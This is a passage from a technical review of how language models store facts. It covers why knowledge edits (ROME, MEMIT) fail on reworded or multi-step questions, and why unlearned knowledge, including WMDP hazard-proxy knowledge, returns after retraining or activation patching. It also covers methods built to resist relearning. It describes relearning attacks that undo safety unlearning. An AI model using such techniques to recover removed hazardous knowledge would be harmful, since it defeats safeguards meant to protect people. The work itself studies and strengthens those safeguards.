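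Transformers add contributions in this way in the residual stream. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several mechanisms contribute to factual recall and that none is sufficient alone. Each mechanism in that study therefore contributes partial evidence for an answer rather than a complete copy of it, but a strong edit can outweigh these contributions in the same way.

### Related and multi-step questions

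ROME ties the new value to a key that the model computes from the subject's name, so an edit to "The Space Needle is in" has little effect on a question that never mentions the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues note that the reversed statement, which starts with Seattle and asks for its landmark, requires a second edit. Even when the name appears, rewording the question changes the key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-J, the average cosine similarity between the keys for an original and a reworded prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

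Asking in another language causes a similar problem. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) compared the change that an English edit makes in Llama 3.1 8B with the change the same fact would need in German. The part of the German change that lay outside the direction of the English change was 0.86 times as large as the English change. Choosing the best layer for each fact reduced this ratio only to 0.77.

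Two-step questions make editing harder still. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", a model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then look up its country. If it identifies the building only in a middle layer, an edit to the Burj Khalifa's country at layer 5 comes too early to help, because the later layers where the model looks up the country are unchanged.

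He and colleagues tried to solve this by writing the same edit into several layers of GPT-J. They tested the edited model on multi-step questions from the MQuAKE benchmark, prompting it to answer without writing out the steps. In the table, all scores except fluency are percentages. Fluency falls when the model's text becomes repetitive.

| Layers edited | Two-step accuracy, first fact edited | Two-step accuracy, second fact edited | Average | Specificity | Fluency |
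|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 | 621 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 | 543 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 | 462 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 290 |

Editing six layers nearly doubled the average accuracy, but all of the gain came from questions in which the second fact had changed, where the new answer is also the correct final answer. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the model can get the two-step question right by answering "Spain" to any question about a building's country. A specificity of 17 percent suggests that the model often does something like this, since it now ranks the new answer higher for most similar subjects.

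When an edit changes the first fact needed to answer a question, giving the new answer everywhere does not help. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the answer to "Which country is the tallest building in?" should be "France", not "Eiffel Tower". Accuracy on these questions fell from 28.3 to 23.3 percent. He and colleagues also found that, of the questions the model would have answered correctly if the edited first-step answer had not been an option, it got 30 percent wrong after the edit to layer 5 and 56 percent wrong after the edits to six layers.

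Some of the gain probably comes from having the fact available at more depths, because a single edit at layer 20 worked better for second facts than one at layer 5. Testing two-step questions that ask for a country but don't involve the Burj Khalifa would show how much of the gain comes from the model repeating "Spain".

The way the copies combine helps explain the side effects. He and colleagues computed a separate edit for each layer, each meant to be strong enough to change the answer by itself, and then inserted all six. MEMIT instead divides one change among its layers. A good error-correcting code would add copies without strengthening the combined signal. Six full-strength edits can produce a signal several times as strong as necessary, and each edit also partly affects similar subjects.

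He and colleagues also found that after an edit, the old answer was still among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 46 percent of cases. They interpret this as the old knowledge competing with a stronger new signal. However, the old answer is usually the same kind of word as the new one, so it might rank fairly high even if the model no longer stored the old fact.

Adding context to the prompt can make the old answer the top-ranked one again. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an edited model correctly named the new US president, but went back to Joe Biden when the prompt first asked whether Biden was president. When a short encyclopedia summary of the old answer came before the question, Llama3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer in 55 percent of cases after ROME edits, 53 percent after MEMIT edits, and 73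 percent after edits with AlphaEdit, a newer method.

These rates do not apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues selected cases where these reversals occur. The added text also names the old answer, so the model may be copying it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to particular attention heads in later layers and argue that these heads hold the old knowledge, but heads that copy from the prompt could have the same effect. Testing with a summary of a third, unrelated answer would help separate the two explanations.

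### What a single copy would predict

Holmov and colleagues tested the mask only on ROME and MEMIT, which are closely related. Xie and colleagues saw reversals after ordinary fine-tuning and after MEND, which uses a second network to choose the weight changes, but we cannot tell from their prompts whether those methods also rely on a strong signal. Fine-tuning can change every layer, so it could in principle alter stored information that ROME does not change.

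ROME leaves old information in place partly because of how it is designed. It changes one matrix in one layer, so whatever the other layers hold survives. The edited matrix is the old one plus an added term, so anyone who knew that term could subtract it and recover the original exactly. The mask is informative because it works even when the terms added by the edits are unknown.

All of this, including every reversal that the mask achieves, could happen with only one copy of the fact. Suppose layer 15 alone stores the old answer and adds 5 to its score, and an edit to layer 6 adds 7 to the new answer's score. The model then gives the new answer, but the old one is still stored in layer 15. Halving the edit reduces its contribution to 3.5, and the model gives the old answer again.

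Researchers could test whether a model holds one copy of the old answer or several complete copies by combining the mask with damage to the weights. They could edit a fact, disable one of the layers thought to store it and then apply the mask. If the old answer still returned, they could repeat the test with each of the other candidate layers. With a single copy, disabling one particular layer should stop the old answer from returning, while with several complete copies it should return whichever layer is disabled.

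## How removed knowledge returns when unlearned models are retrained

Unlearning has a harder goal than editing, because it should leave nothing from which the model could recover the knowledge. To check this, researchers train the unlearned model further and see whether the knowledge returns. It often does, which is what we would expect if the weights held copies that unlearning had missed. But a fact can also return when the weights hold only one copy, or when they hold none and the new training teaches it again.

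### What unlearning methods change

Most unlearning methods train the model on two collections of text, a forget set that contains the unwanted knowledge and a retain set meant to preserve the rest of what the model knows. The methods differ mainly in how they use the forget set.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the forget set less probable instead of more probable. Log probability can fall without limit, so the method has no natural stopping point and can ruin the whole model.

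Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It compares a text's probability under the current model, π, with its probability under the original model, π₀, and minimizes

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π/π₀)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the brake. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, show that NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2σ(β log(π/π₀)). With β = 1, this multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. The pressure to forget therefore fades as the text becomes improbable.

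Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) minimizes |**h** − *c***u**|² for each token of the forget set, where **h** is the activation at a chosen layer, **u** is a fixed random vector and *c* sets its length. A second term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden topic comes up.

None of these objectives specifies which weights should lose the knowledge. A model can satisfy them by deleting a fact, learning to block its use, or weakening every copy of it a little. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the right answer's score and the best wrong answer scores 3. Halving all five contributions lowers the right answer's score to 2.5, so the model gets the question wrong even though every copy remains at half strength.

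### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal an exact definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose the year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the weights afterward should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer has to be zero, meaning the weights contain no information about the answer.

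Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They chose facts that barely help in guessing one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and split them into two groups, T and V. They unlearned both groups, retrained the model on T alone and then measured its accuracy on V. The retraining data contained no answers to the questions in V, so if the model could answer them again, the information must still have been in its weights.

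In earlier tests, researchers usually retrained the model on the forgotten facts themselves and measured how quickly it recovered, so the retraining supplied the answers. In the split test, retraining on T can only improve the model's answers on V by undoing something that unlearning did to both groups of facts.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5 percent. They tested three sets of facts that the model had learned during pretraining on general text: the event years, subjects from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. After retraining on T, the unlearned models' accuracy on V was at least 88 percent of the original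 model's accuracy after the same retraining.

This ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent by guessing, which is a ratio of 42 percent. A ratio of 88 percent corresponds to a score of 52.8 percent, or about 79 percent of the original advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

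The result was different for a fourth collection, which paired invented names with random years of birth. The researchers taught the model these facts by fine-tuning, a short additional round of training. They first reported that these facts returned too, but a reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. In a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post that introduces the paper, Roger explains that the facts did not return after they fixed this error. This suggests that unlearning had removed the facts from the weights.

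A commenter on the post suggested that random birthdays might be unusual because the model must memorize each one separately. Unlearning might then be more thorough, or retraining on some birthdays might have no effect on the others. A stress test on the same birthdays counts against the second possibility. The researchers trained the facts into one set of layers and applied gradient ascent only to other layers, so the layers that stored the facts could not have changed. Retraining on T brought back V. The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays, which makes the lack of recovery after ordinary unlearning more informative.

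The stress test also showed that unlearning can fail without redundancy. Gradient ascent never changed the layers that held the facts, so the facts survived, and the other layers only learned to suppress them.

A low score on V is still weaker evidence than a high one. The discussion under the post describes a hypothetical model that reveals a fact only when the prompt contains a secret password. The fact would be in its weights, but retraining on other facts might never expose it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues propose examining the weights by translating vectors stored in them into the words they promote. This does not require the right retraining data, but an unlearning method could be trained to remove the traces this test detects and leave others behind.

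### Regrowth in other neurons

Knowledge can also return after researchers destroy the parts of a model that held it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied small models fine-tuned to find and label names in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models.

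In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, this almost eliminated the ability to label names. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of labels that were correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

After retraining, different neurons responded most strongly to place names. Before the damage, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to them, at 22 percent. After retraining, the last layer's share had fallen to 9 percent, and the largest share was 20 percent, two layers earlier. The neurons that came to respond to place names had tended to respond to related words previously. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most to words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After two passes of retraining it responded to "Palestinian",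 "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to both "Malaysian" and "Bronze".

The knowledge regrew in new places rather than surviving in old ones. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could relearn the task from them. Relearning took two passes, not much faster than the three the models originally needed. The surviving neurons gave the model a useful starting point, but they did not need to hold a second copy of what it had lost. In the split-fact test, by contrast, the retraining data did not contain the answers, so the model could not have relearned V from it.

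The comparison with random damage is also less clear in DistilGPT2, another small model, than in DistilBERT. Removing the neurons ranked as most associated with place names lowered DistilGPT2's F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 0.219. The ranking therefore did not identify the neurons that this model depended on most. The ranking also compares neurons only with one another, so some of the remaining neurons would have ranked highest after the removal even if none had learned anything new.

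Kodama and colleagues saw the other pattern in their two-layer networks, where the weights that encoded the target barely changed during unlearning. A single method could produce both patterns in a language model, so the return of a capability is weak evidence of where it came from.

### Shifts that retraining easily reverses

Xiao and colleagues investigated why retraining on T brings back V. They computed the principal components, or main directions of variation, of Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the forget set. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounted for the rest. The researchers then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component and how much of this movement retraining reversed.

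The first measure, the change ratio, is the size of the movement along one component divided by the sum of the sizes along all components. If unlearning moves an activation by 8 units along the first component, 1.5 along the second and 0.5 along the third, the change ratios are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

The recovery ratio is the distance retraining moves the activation back along a component, divided by the distance unlearning moved it. If retraining reverses 7.6 of the 8 units along the first component, the recovery ratio is 0.95. A ratio of 1 means retraining undid the whole change, and 0 means it undid none of it.

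Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and these were also the easiest to restore, often with recovery ratios above 0.9. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate law for this. If σ² is the variance of the activations along a component, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant, then

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*).

Ten steps of retraining give 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99 percent, recovery along a dominant component with *c*σ² = 0.5, but only 1 − e^(−0.05), or 5 percent, along a minor component with *c*σ² = 0.005. If unlearning had moved the activation by 8 units along the dominant component and 0.5 along the minor one, retraining would leave about 0.05 of the first change and 0.48 of the second. Nearly all of the remaining effect would come from the minor component, even though its change was originally much smaller.

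Dominant components reflect what many texts share, such as topic or grammar, so retraining on T also moves the activations for V along these components. Minor components reflect what is particular to each text, so the changes from different examples tend to cancel out.

The derivation treats the network as nearly linear for small changes to its weights and assumes that the retraining data have the same dominant components as the forgotten data. It also predicts that minor components will eventually recover, but a hundred times more slowly in this example. Xiao and colleagues also argue that cancellation between examples should prevent full recovery however long training lasts, but this does not follow from the law.

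They turned the idea into a method called Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the average activation and the most dominant components from the calculation of the unlearning loss. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of MLPs perpendicular to what they were before. They also combined it with an earlier technique called Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes common directions from each weight update. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, before and after retraining on other questions from it, along with the unlearned model's general knowledge as measured by MMLU:

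| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

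Retraining restored 90 percent of the lost accuracy after RMU but only 18 percent after the best combination, which also preserved almost all of the model's general knowledge. On the biology part of WMDP, retraining after this combination raised accuracy only from 22.8 to 26.4 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The original model scored 64.0 percent.

MCU accounts for only part of the drop in the score after retraining. Adding it to plain RMU lowered the score by less than one point. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered it by 18.6 points, and adding MCU to that combination lowered it by another 5.6. But CIR and MCU both steer unlearning away from common directions, so the results as a whole support the proposed explanation.

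As a control, Xiao and colleagues repeated the best combination but removed 32 less dominant components, or 32 random directions, instead of the dominant ones. The scores after retraining were 36.9 and 37.6, about the same as without MCU, so the benefit came from avoiding the dominant components in particular.

### The form of the retraining text

T and V may share something as superficial as sentence structure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers took a model that had learned about all of them, made it unlearn ten, and then checked whether it could still give an author's full name when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date.

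The unlearned model was retrained separately on two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the same ten authors, such as where a named author was born. The second set was about different authors but asked for their full names, in the same form as the test questions. The second set restored the forgotten names more effectively for all three unlearning methods. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, it brought names back after a few updates, while the first set restored none even after long retraining.

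This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contained the missing names. A typical example gave the author's name and asked for the birthplace, the reverse of the test question. The other set contained no information about the forgotten authors. An invented full name is almost impossible to guess, and the researchers counted only exact answers as correct, so the names must have survived in the weights.

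The result also complicates the finding about random birthdays, because the invented authors' names returned even though the model had learned about them through fine-tuning too. Learning a fact late in training is therefore not enough to make it easy to remove.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also re-examined the conclusion from BLUR, an earlier benchmark, that retraining text restores more when its topic is closer to the forgotten material. BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so models trained on the larger ones received more updates. When the researchers used the same number of updates for each set and recorded the best result along the way, the advantage of related topics mostly disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about the books.

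The filler result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was measured with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words two answers share in the same order. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlearning That Lasts* that ROUGE-L often doesn't match human judgments of whether an answer is correct. If unlearning has left a model producing garbled text, almost any further training could make its sentences more normal and raise the score without restoring any facts. The experiment with invented authors avoids this problem by requiring the exact name.

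The explanation based on sentence form fits well with the one based on dominant components, because grammar is among the things that many texts share. The researchers found that questions of the same form produced similar activations in the unlearned model and changed its weights in similar directions. If unlearning mainly teaches a model not to answer a certain kind of question, training it to answer other questions of that kind should undo the unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* therefore proposes rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, which made the forgotten answers less likely to return.

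### Inference from related knowledge

A model might also infer a removed fact from others it retains. One commenter on Roger's post imagined removing everything about Harry Potter from a model and nothing else. The remaining knowledge might constrain what was missing so closely that a few new examples would restore it. The reply was that such a removal might give little protection anyway, since someone could use the remaining knowledge to reconstruct the missing information.

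Whether inference can explain a recovery depends on the kind of knowledge. General chemistry knowledge helps with many chemistry questions, so Deeb and Roger grouped related MMLU subjects before splitting them and removed overlapping questions from WMDP. Knowing the years of some events helps narrow down the years of others, but rarely to the exact year. Inference could explain the measured recovery of these dates only if it worked almost as well as memory.

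An image classifier can stop recognizing a kind of object but keep the features needed to recognize it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made networks forget one of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. One method, which trains on random labels, left the network unable to identify any images of the forgotten kind correctly. But when the researchers trained a new linear readout on its last-layer features, the readout recognized 92.5 percent of those images, compared with 94.0 percent for the original network.

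The same kind of readout reached 77.4 percent on a network that had never seen the forgotten kind of object, so this result is not enough to show that the knowledge survived almost completely. Features learned from other objects were enough for most of the recognition. In a similar test with 100 kinds of object, the network that had never seen the forgotten kind scored higher than the original, 85.2 against 75.0 percent, so the readout could not be used to tell whether anything had survived.

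### Why one surviving copy is enough

A numerical example shows how retraining on T can bring back V even when the weights hold each fact only once. Suppose the right answer to every question initially scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 3. Unlearning leaves the stored facts alone but subtracts 4 from the right answer on questions of the forgotten kind. The right answers now score 1, so the model gets all of these questions wrong. Retraining on T raises the scores of its right answers, and the easiest way to do this for all of T at once is to shrink the shared subtraction. When the subtraction has fallen to 1, the right answers in V score 4 and again outscore the wrong ones, although the retraining data included none of them.

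Gao and colleagues found that unlearning in image networks often left the features of a forgotten class intact and only misaligned the final classifier with them. Adjusting the classifier alone matched the measured success of methods that changed the whole network.

Redundancy could be present in such cases, but it does not explain the recovery by itself. Suppose a fact in V has five copies and unlearning destroys three. Retraining on unrelated facts in T creates no training pressure to strengthen the remaining two. Explaining the return of V still requires a change that affects both V and T, and such a change would explain it even if each fact had only one copy.

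If unlearning actually damaged the stored facts, extra copies might let a model keep a fact it would otherwise lose permanently. To detect this, researchers would have to remove the shared suppression and then damage the candidate storage locations one by one, as in the proposed test for edited facts. The retraining studies described here did not do this.

### Supplying the original model's activations

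Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, bypassed unlearning without retraining. They gave the same question to an original model and an unlearned version of it. They then replaced the unlearned model's activations at one layer with the original's and let the unlearned model finish the computation. The procedure requires the original model, which already has the knowledge, so its main use is to study what unlearning changed.

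Researchers tested three versions of Zephyr-7B, unlearned with RMU, ELM and a variant of NPO, on 100 held-out biology questions from WMDP. The RMU version differed from the original model only in layers 6 to 8. Replacing its activations after layer 6 with the original's restored the original accuracy, even though the altered layers 7 and 8 still ran afterward. The ELM version, which differed in layers 5 to 8, recovered more gradually and needed the original's activations from almost all of those layers. The NPO version, in which the whole model had changed, returned to the original accuracy when the replacement came after layers 11 to 13. General knowledge hardly changed in any of these tests.

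Replacing the activations after layer 8 is uninformative for RMU and ELM, because every later layer is identical to the original model's and the output has to match. The result of replacing them after layer 6 suggests that RMU's effect depends mostly on its first altered layer, and that the other two altered layers do not block the knowledge when they receive normal input.

However, the original model may have supplied the knowledge. Its early layers could have retrieved the facts and written them into the activations, so that the unlearned model only had to turn them into an answer. Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge this and report a further test in which a direction computed from the unlearned model alone recovered part of the lost accuracy. Some of the knowledge had therefore survived, but the experiments do not show how much or in how many places. RMU and ELM leave most layers unchanged,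 so any facts stored there would survive even if the model held each one only once.

### Methods that resist relearning

Singh and colleagues developed JensUn, a method that trains a model to answer questions about the forgotten topic with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on other questions. It measures both goals with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two probability distributions with their average and has a fixed upper limit.

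The choice of measure affects how abruptly training starts. At first, the model gives "No idea" a very low probability, *q*. With the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, the total size of the gradient on the model's scores is 2(1 − *q*). With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it is *q*(1 − *q*) log((1 + *q*)/*q*). If *q* is 0.01, the two sizes are 1.98 and about 0.05. JensUn therefore starts with small changes, which the training on other questions can balance, and can run for longer without ruining the model.

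The main test used 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the eruption of Krakatoa. The researchers asked each question in many different wordings and counted the knowledge as present if the model answered any of them correctly. By this strict standard, the original Llama 3.2 3B model knew 76 percent of the answers. The table gives the percentage known after 400 steps of unlearning and after two kinds of further training:

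| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The length of unlearning affected how much knowledge returned. After only 200 steps, JensUn had reduced the score to zero, but training on the retain set brought it back to 23 percent. Two models that seem to have forgotten equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much they can recover. All the methods trained on several wordings of each question, so varied wording alone cannot explain JensUn's advantage.

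RMU also did much better here than in the cybersecurity test, where nearly all the knowledge returned. The retraining data probably explain some of the difference, since Xiao and colleagues retrained on part of the forgotten material. In the closest equivalent test of JensUn, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on two of the five historical subjects and tested it on the other three. It answered 5 percent of those questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 15 percent after 1,000. Some knowledge had survived, but far less than in the 2024 experiments.

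Rounding the model's weights to 8 or 4 bits did not bring the answers back either. This is a useful separate check because rounding can erase small weight changes that were hiding knowledge. But JensUn trains the model to refuse, and a refusal that is hard to undo could still hide an intact fact.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, try to directly maximize how slowly a model relearns. They retrain the model on the forgotten data and, at each step, record how far its loss is above the lowest it can reach. The sum of these gaps is the relearning convergence delay. For a gap that starts at 2, the delay is 4 if the gap halves at every step and 20 if it shrinks by a tenth at every step.

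Their method combines gradient ascent with small, repeated steps toward the random weights of an untrained network, while training on the retain set preserves the rest of what the network learned. In image classifiers, it greatly delayed the return of the forgotten content and kept accuracy close to that of networks retrained without the forgotten data. In image generators, however, adding both parts of the method to an existing technique called ESD shortened the delay slightly, lowering the score from 538 to 517, even though the generators produced less of the forgotten content before retraining.

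A long delay also does not always mean the knowledge was removed. If the gap halves at every step but starts at 4, the delay doubles to 8, although the model relearns at the same rate. A method can therefore raise its score by making the initial answers worse. Damage that slows all of a network's learning raises the score too. In the tests on image classifiers, the existing method SalUn had long delays but performed poorly on the data it was supposed to retain. The right target is the delay of a model that never saw the data, which may be well below the maximum.

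The more successful methods are evidence against any claim that redundancy makes removal impossible. Redundancy protects a message against a limited amount of damage, but an unlearning method that trains the whole network can change as many places as it needs to. Its gradient reaches every copy that contributes to the answer and misses only copies that have no effect on the output, like the dormant backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues. If such copies exist, they would start to contribute once the active ones were gone, and further unlearning could then reach them too. That may be one reason why JensUn's results lasted better after 400 steps than after 200, although more thorough suppression of a single copy would have the same effect.

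## Experiments that change how knowledge is stored during training

Editing and relearning studies usually start from a finished model, so researchers have to infer how it stored a fact. Experiments that change training give more direct evidence of cause. If two otherwise similar models learn the same facts in different ways and then go through the same unlearning, any consistent difference in the result must come from how they learned the facts.

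### Several wordings of the same fact

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned one version of each model on a single wording of every fact and another version on three wordings. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B on 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as the name of someone's father. They also fine-tuned Llama2-7B on an extended version of TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

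They then removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to overfit the unwanted text, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model.

Stronger unlearning removes more of the target facts but also damages other facts, so the researchers scored how selective the removal was. A score of 1 means the model lost all the target facts before it lost any others, and 0.5 means it lost target and other facts at the same rate. The main test used wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning.

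Training on three wordings generally made unlearning more selective, but the effect was small. Wu and colleagues report that models trained this way did at least as well in 44 of 48 comparisons, but half of those comparisons use a score that is also higher when a model knew the facts better at the start. On the score that corrects for this, the average over all settings rose only from 0.605 to 0.635, and individual differences ranged from −0.04 to +0.10.

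Over five passes through the training texts, one version of Llama2-7B was trained on each fact 15 times and the other five times. If more repetition creates more copies of a fact and makes it harder to remove, unlearning should have been clearly harder in the version with 15 exposures. Even a small improvement in unlearning for that version counts against this rule.

A shared encoding could explain the result. After training on one wording, Llama2-7B gave the missing word an average probability of 0.95 in the original sentence but only 0.47 in new wordings. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to that sentence. After training on three wordings, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68. If a model uses one stored link between father and son for every wording, changing that link can remove the fact from all of them. If it memorizes each sentence separately, unlearning one may leave the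 others intact. Wu and colleagues did not examine the weights for a shared encoding. They also did not retrain the unlearned models, so the facts might have returned equally easily in both versions.

Removing one fact from a longer text was much harder. The researchers trained further models on paragraphs that each summarized everything about one person. The table gives average scores on the invented people across the three models:

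| Training text | Facts to forget | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 100 scattered facts | 0.61 |
| Three sentences per fact | 100 scattered facts | 0.64 |
| Three paragraphs per person | 100 scattered facts | 0.52 |
| Three paragraphs per person | Everything about 12 people | 0.57 |
| Paragraphs made of separate sentences | 100 scattered facts | 0.61 |

The last row covers only four of the six unlearning settings. Ordinary paragraphs scored 0.50 in those four, so the model lost the target facts and the facts it should have kept equally quickly.

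This happened even when the unlearning text was a single sentence about the target fact, so the facts must have become entangled while the model was learning them. An error-correcting code that mixes several facts in the same symbols would entangle them, but so would any encoding that facts share. A fact seems easier to remove when its different wordings share an encoding, but it is harder to remove when it shares one with other facts. Neither effect requires the model to store a second copy of the fact.

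### Facts that appear often

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found that frequent facts are harder to unlearn (*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*). They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some biographies ten times as often as others, in varied wordings. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about either the more frequent or the less frequent biographies.

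Scores on the questions fell below 20 percent for both groups. But when the researchers had the smallest model complete the biographies, it scored about 20 points higher on the frequent ones. Larger models also lost the answers but kept more of the biographies. OLMo-7B showed a similar pattern with real facts, such as the capitals of countries, when one group was at least 100 times as common in its training data as the other.

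Differences between the studies could explain why repetition helped in one and hurt in the other. Krishnan and colleagues made 100 passes through the data and compared what survived once the models had stopped answering. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models for a few passes and measured forgetting against the damage to other facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, in models that handle images and text, fine-tuned knowledge collapses much faster under unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. The benefit of paraphrases may therefore not extend to pretraining.

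Repetition can strengthen a single copy of a fact, so the frequency effect is not evidence of extra copies either. Suppose a model stores two facts once each, and the right answer scores 6 for the frequent fact and 4 for the rare one, while the best wrong answer scores 3 for both. If unlearning subtracts 2 from each right answer, the model still gets the frequent fact right (4 against 3) but gets the rare one wrong (2 against 3).

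### Steering knowledge into removable weights

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) controlled where a model stores knowledge. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), is a form of gradient routing, which limits which weights each training example can change. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and wanted to confine its knowledge of biology to a small part that they could delete. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

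Training treats three groups of articles differently:

- For biology articles, the whole network runs, but only the reserved weights change.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For all remaining articles, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

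Labelling inevitably misses some of the biology in a training set. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew only as much Spanish as ordinary training would have taught it from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. Training can therefore concentrate knowledge in a chosen place, so learning does not have to duplicate it widely.

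### Excess relearning speed

Shilov and colleagues needed a baseline model that was never trained on biology to find out how much biology was left in the Wikipedia model. They approximated one by filtering the training data. Their weak filter removed only biology articles. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which often contain biology, so the resulting model is closer to one never trained on the subject.

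They retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. For comparison, they also applied RMU to the model trained on everything.

Excess relearning speed is the number of steps the never-trained baseline needs divided by the number the unlearned model needs. A value of 1 means that the model had no measurable head start. With strict filtering as the baseline, the results are:

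| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Excess relearning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 7 |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million | 1.1 |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million | 1 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 1 |

*Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar measure, the Anamnesis Index, but its scale is reversed. It is near 1 when unlearning has worked and much lower when information remains.

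A factor of 7 does not mean that the model kept seven copies. RMU changed only the MLP weights in three of the 16 layers, so a single copy elsewhere could have sped up relearning just as much. The ratio also depends on the chosen endpoint and does not show how relearning progressed before it. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first than that of a weakly filtered model with equal general ability, and the two curves met later. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

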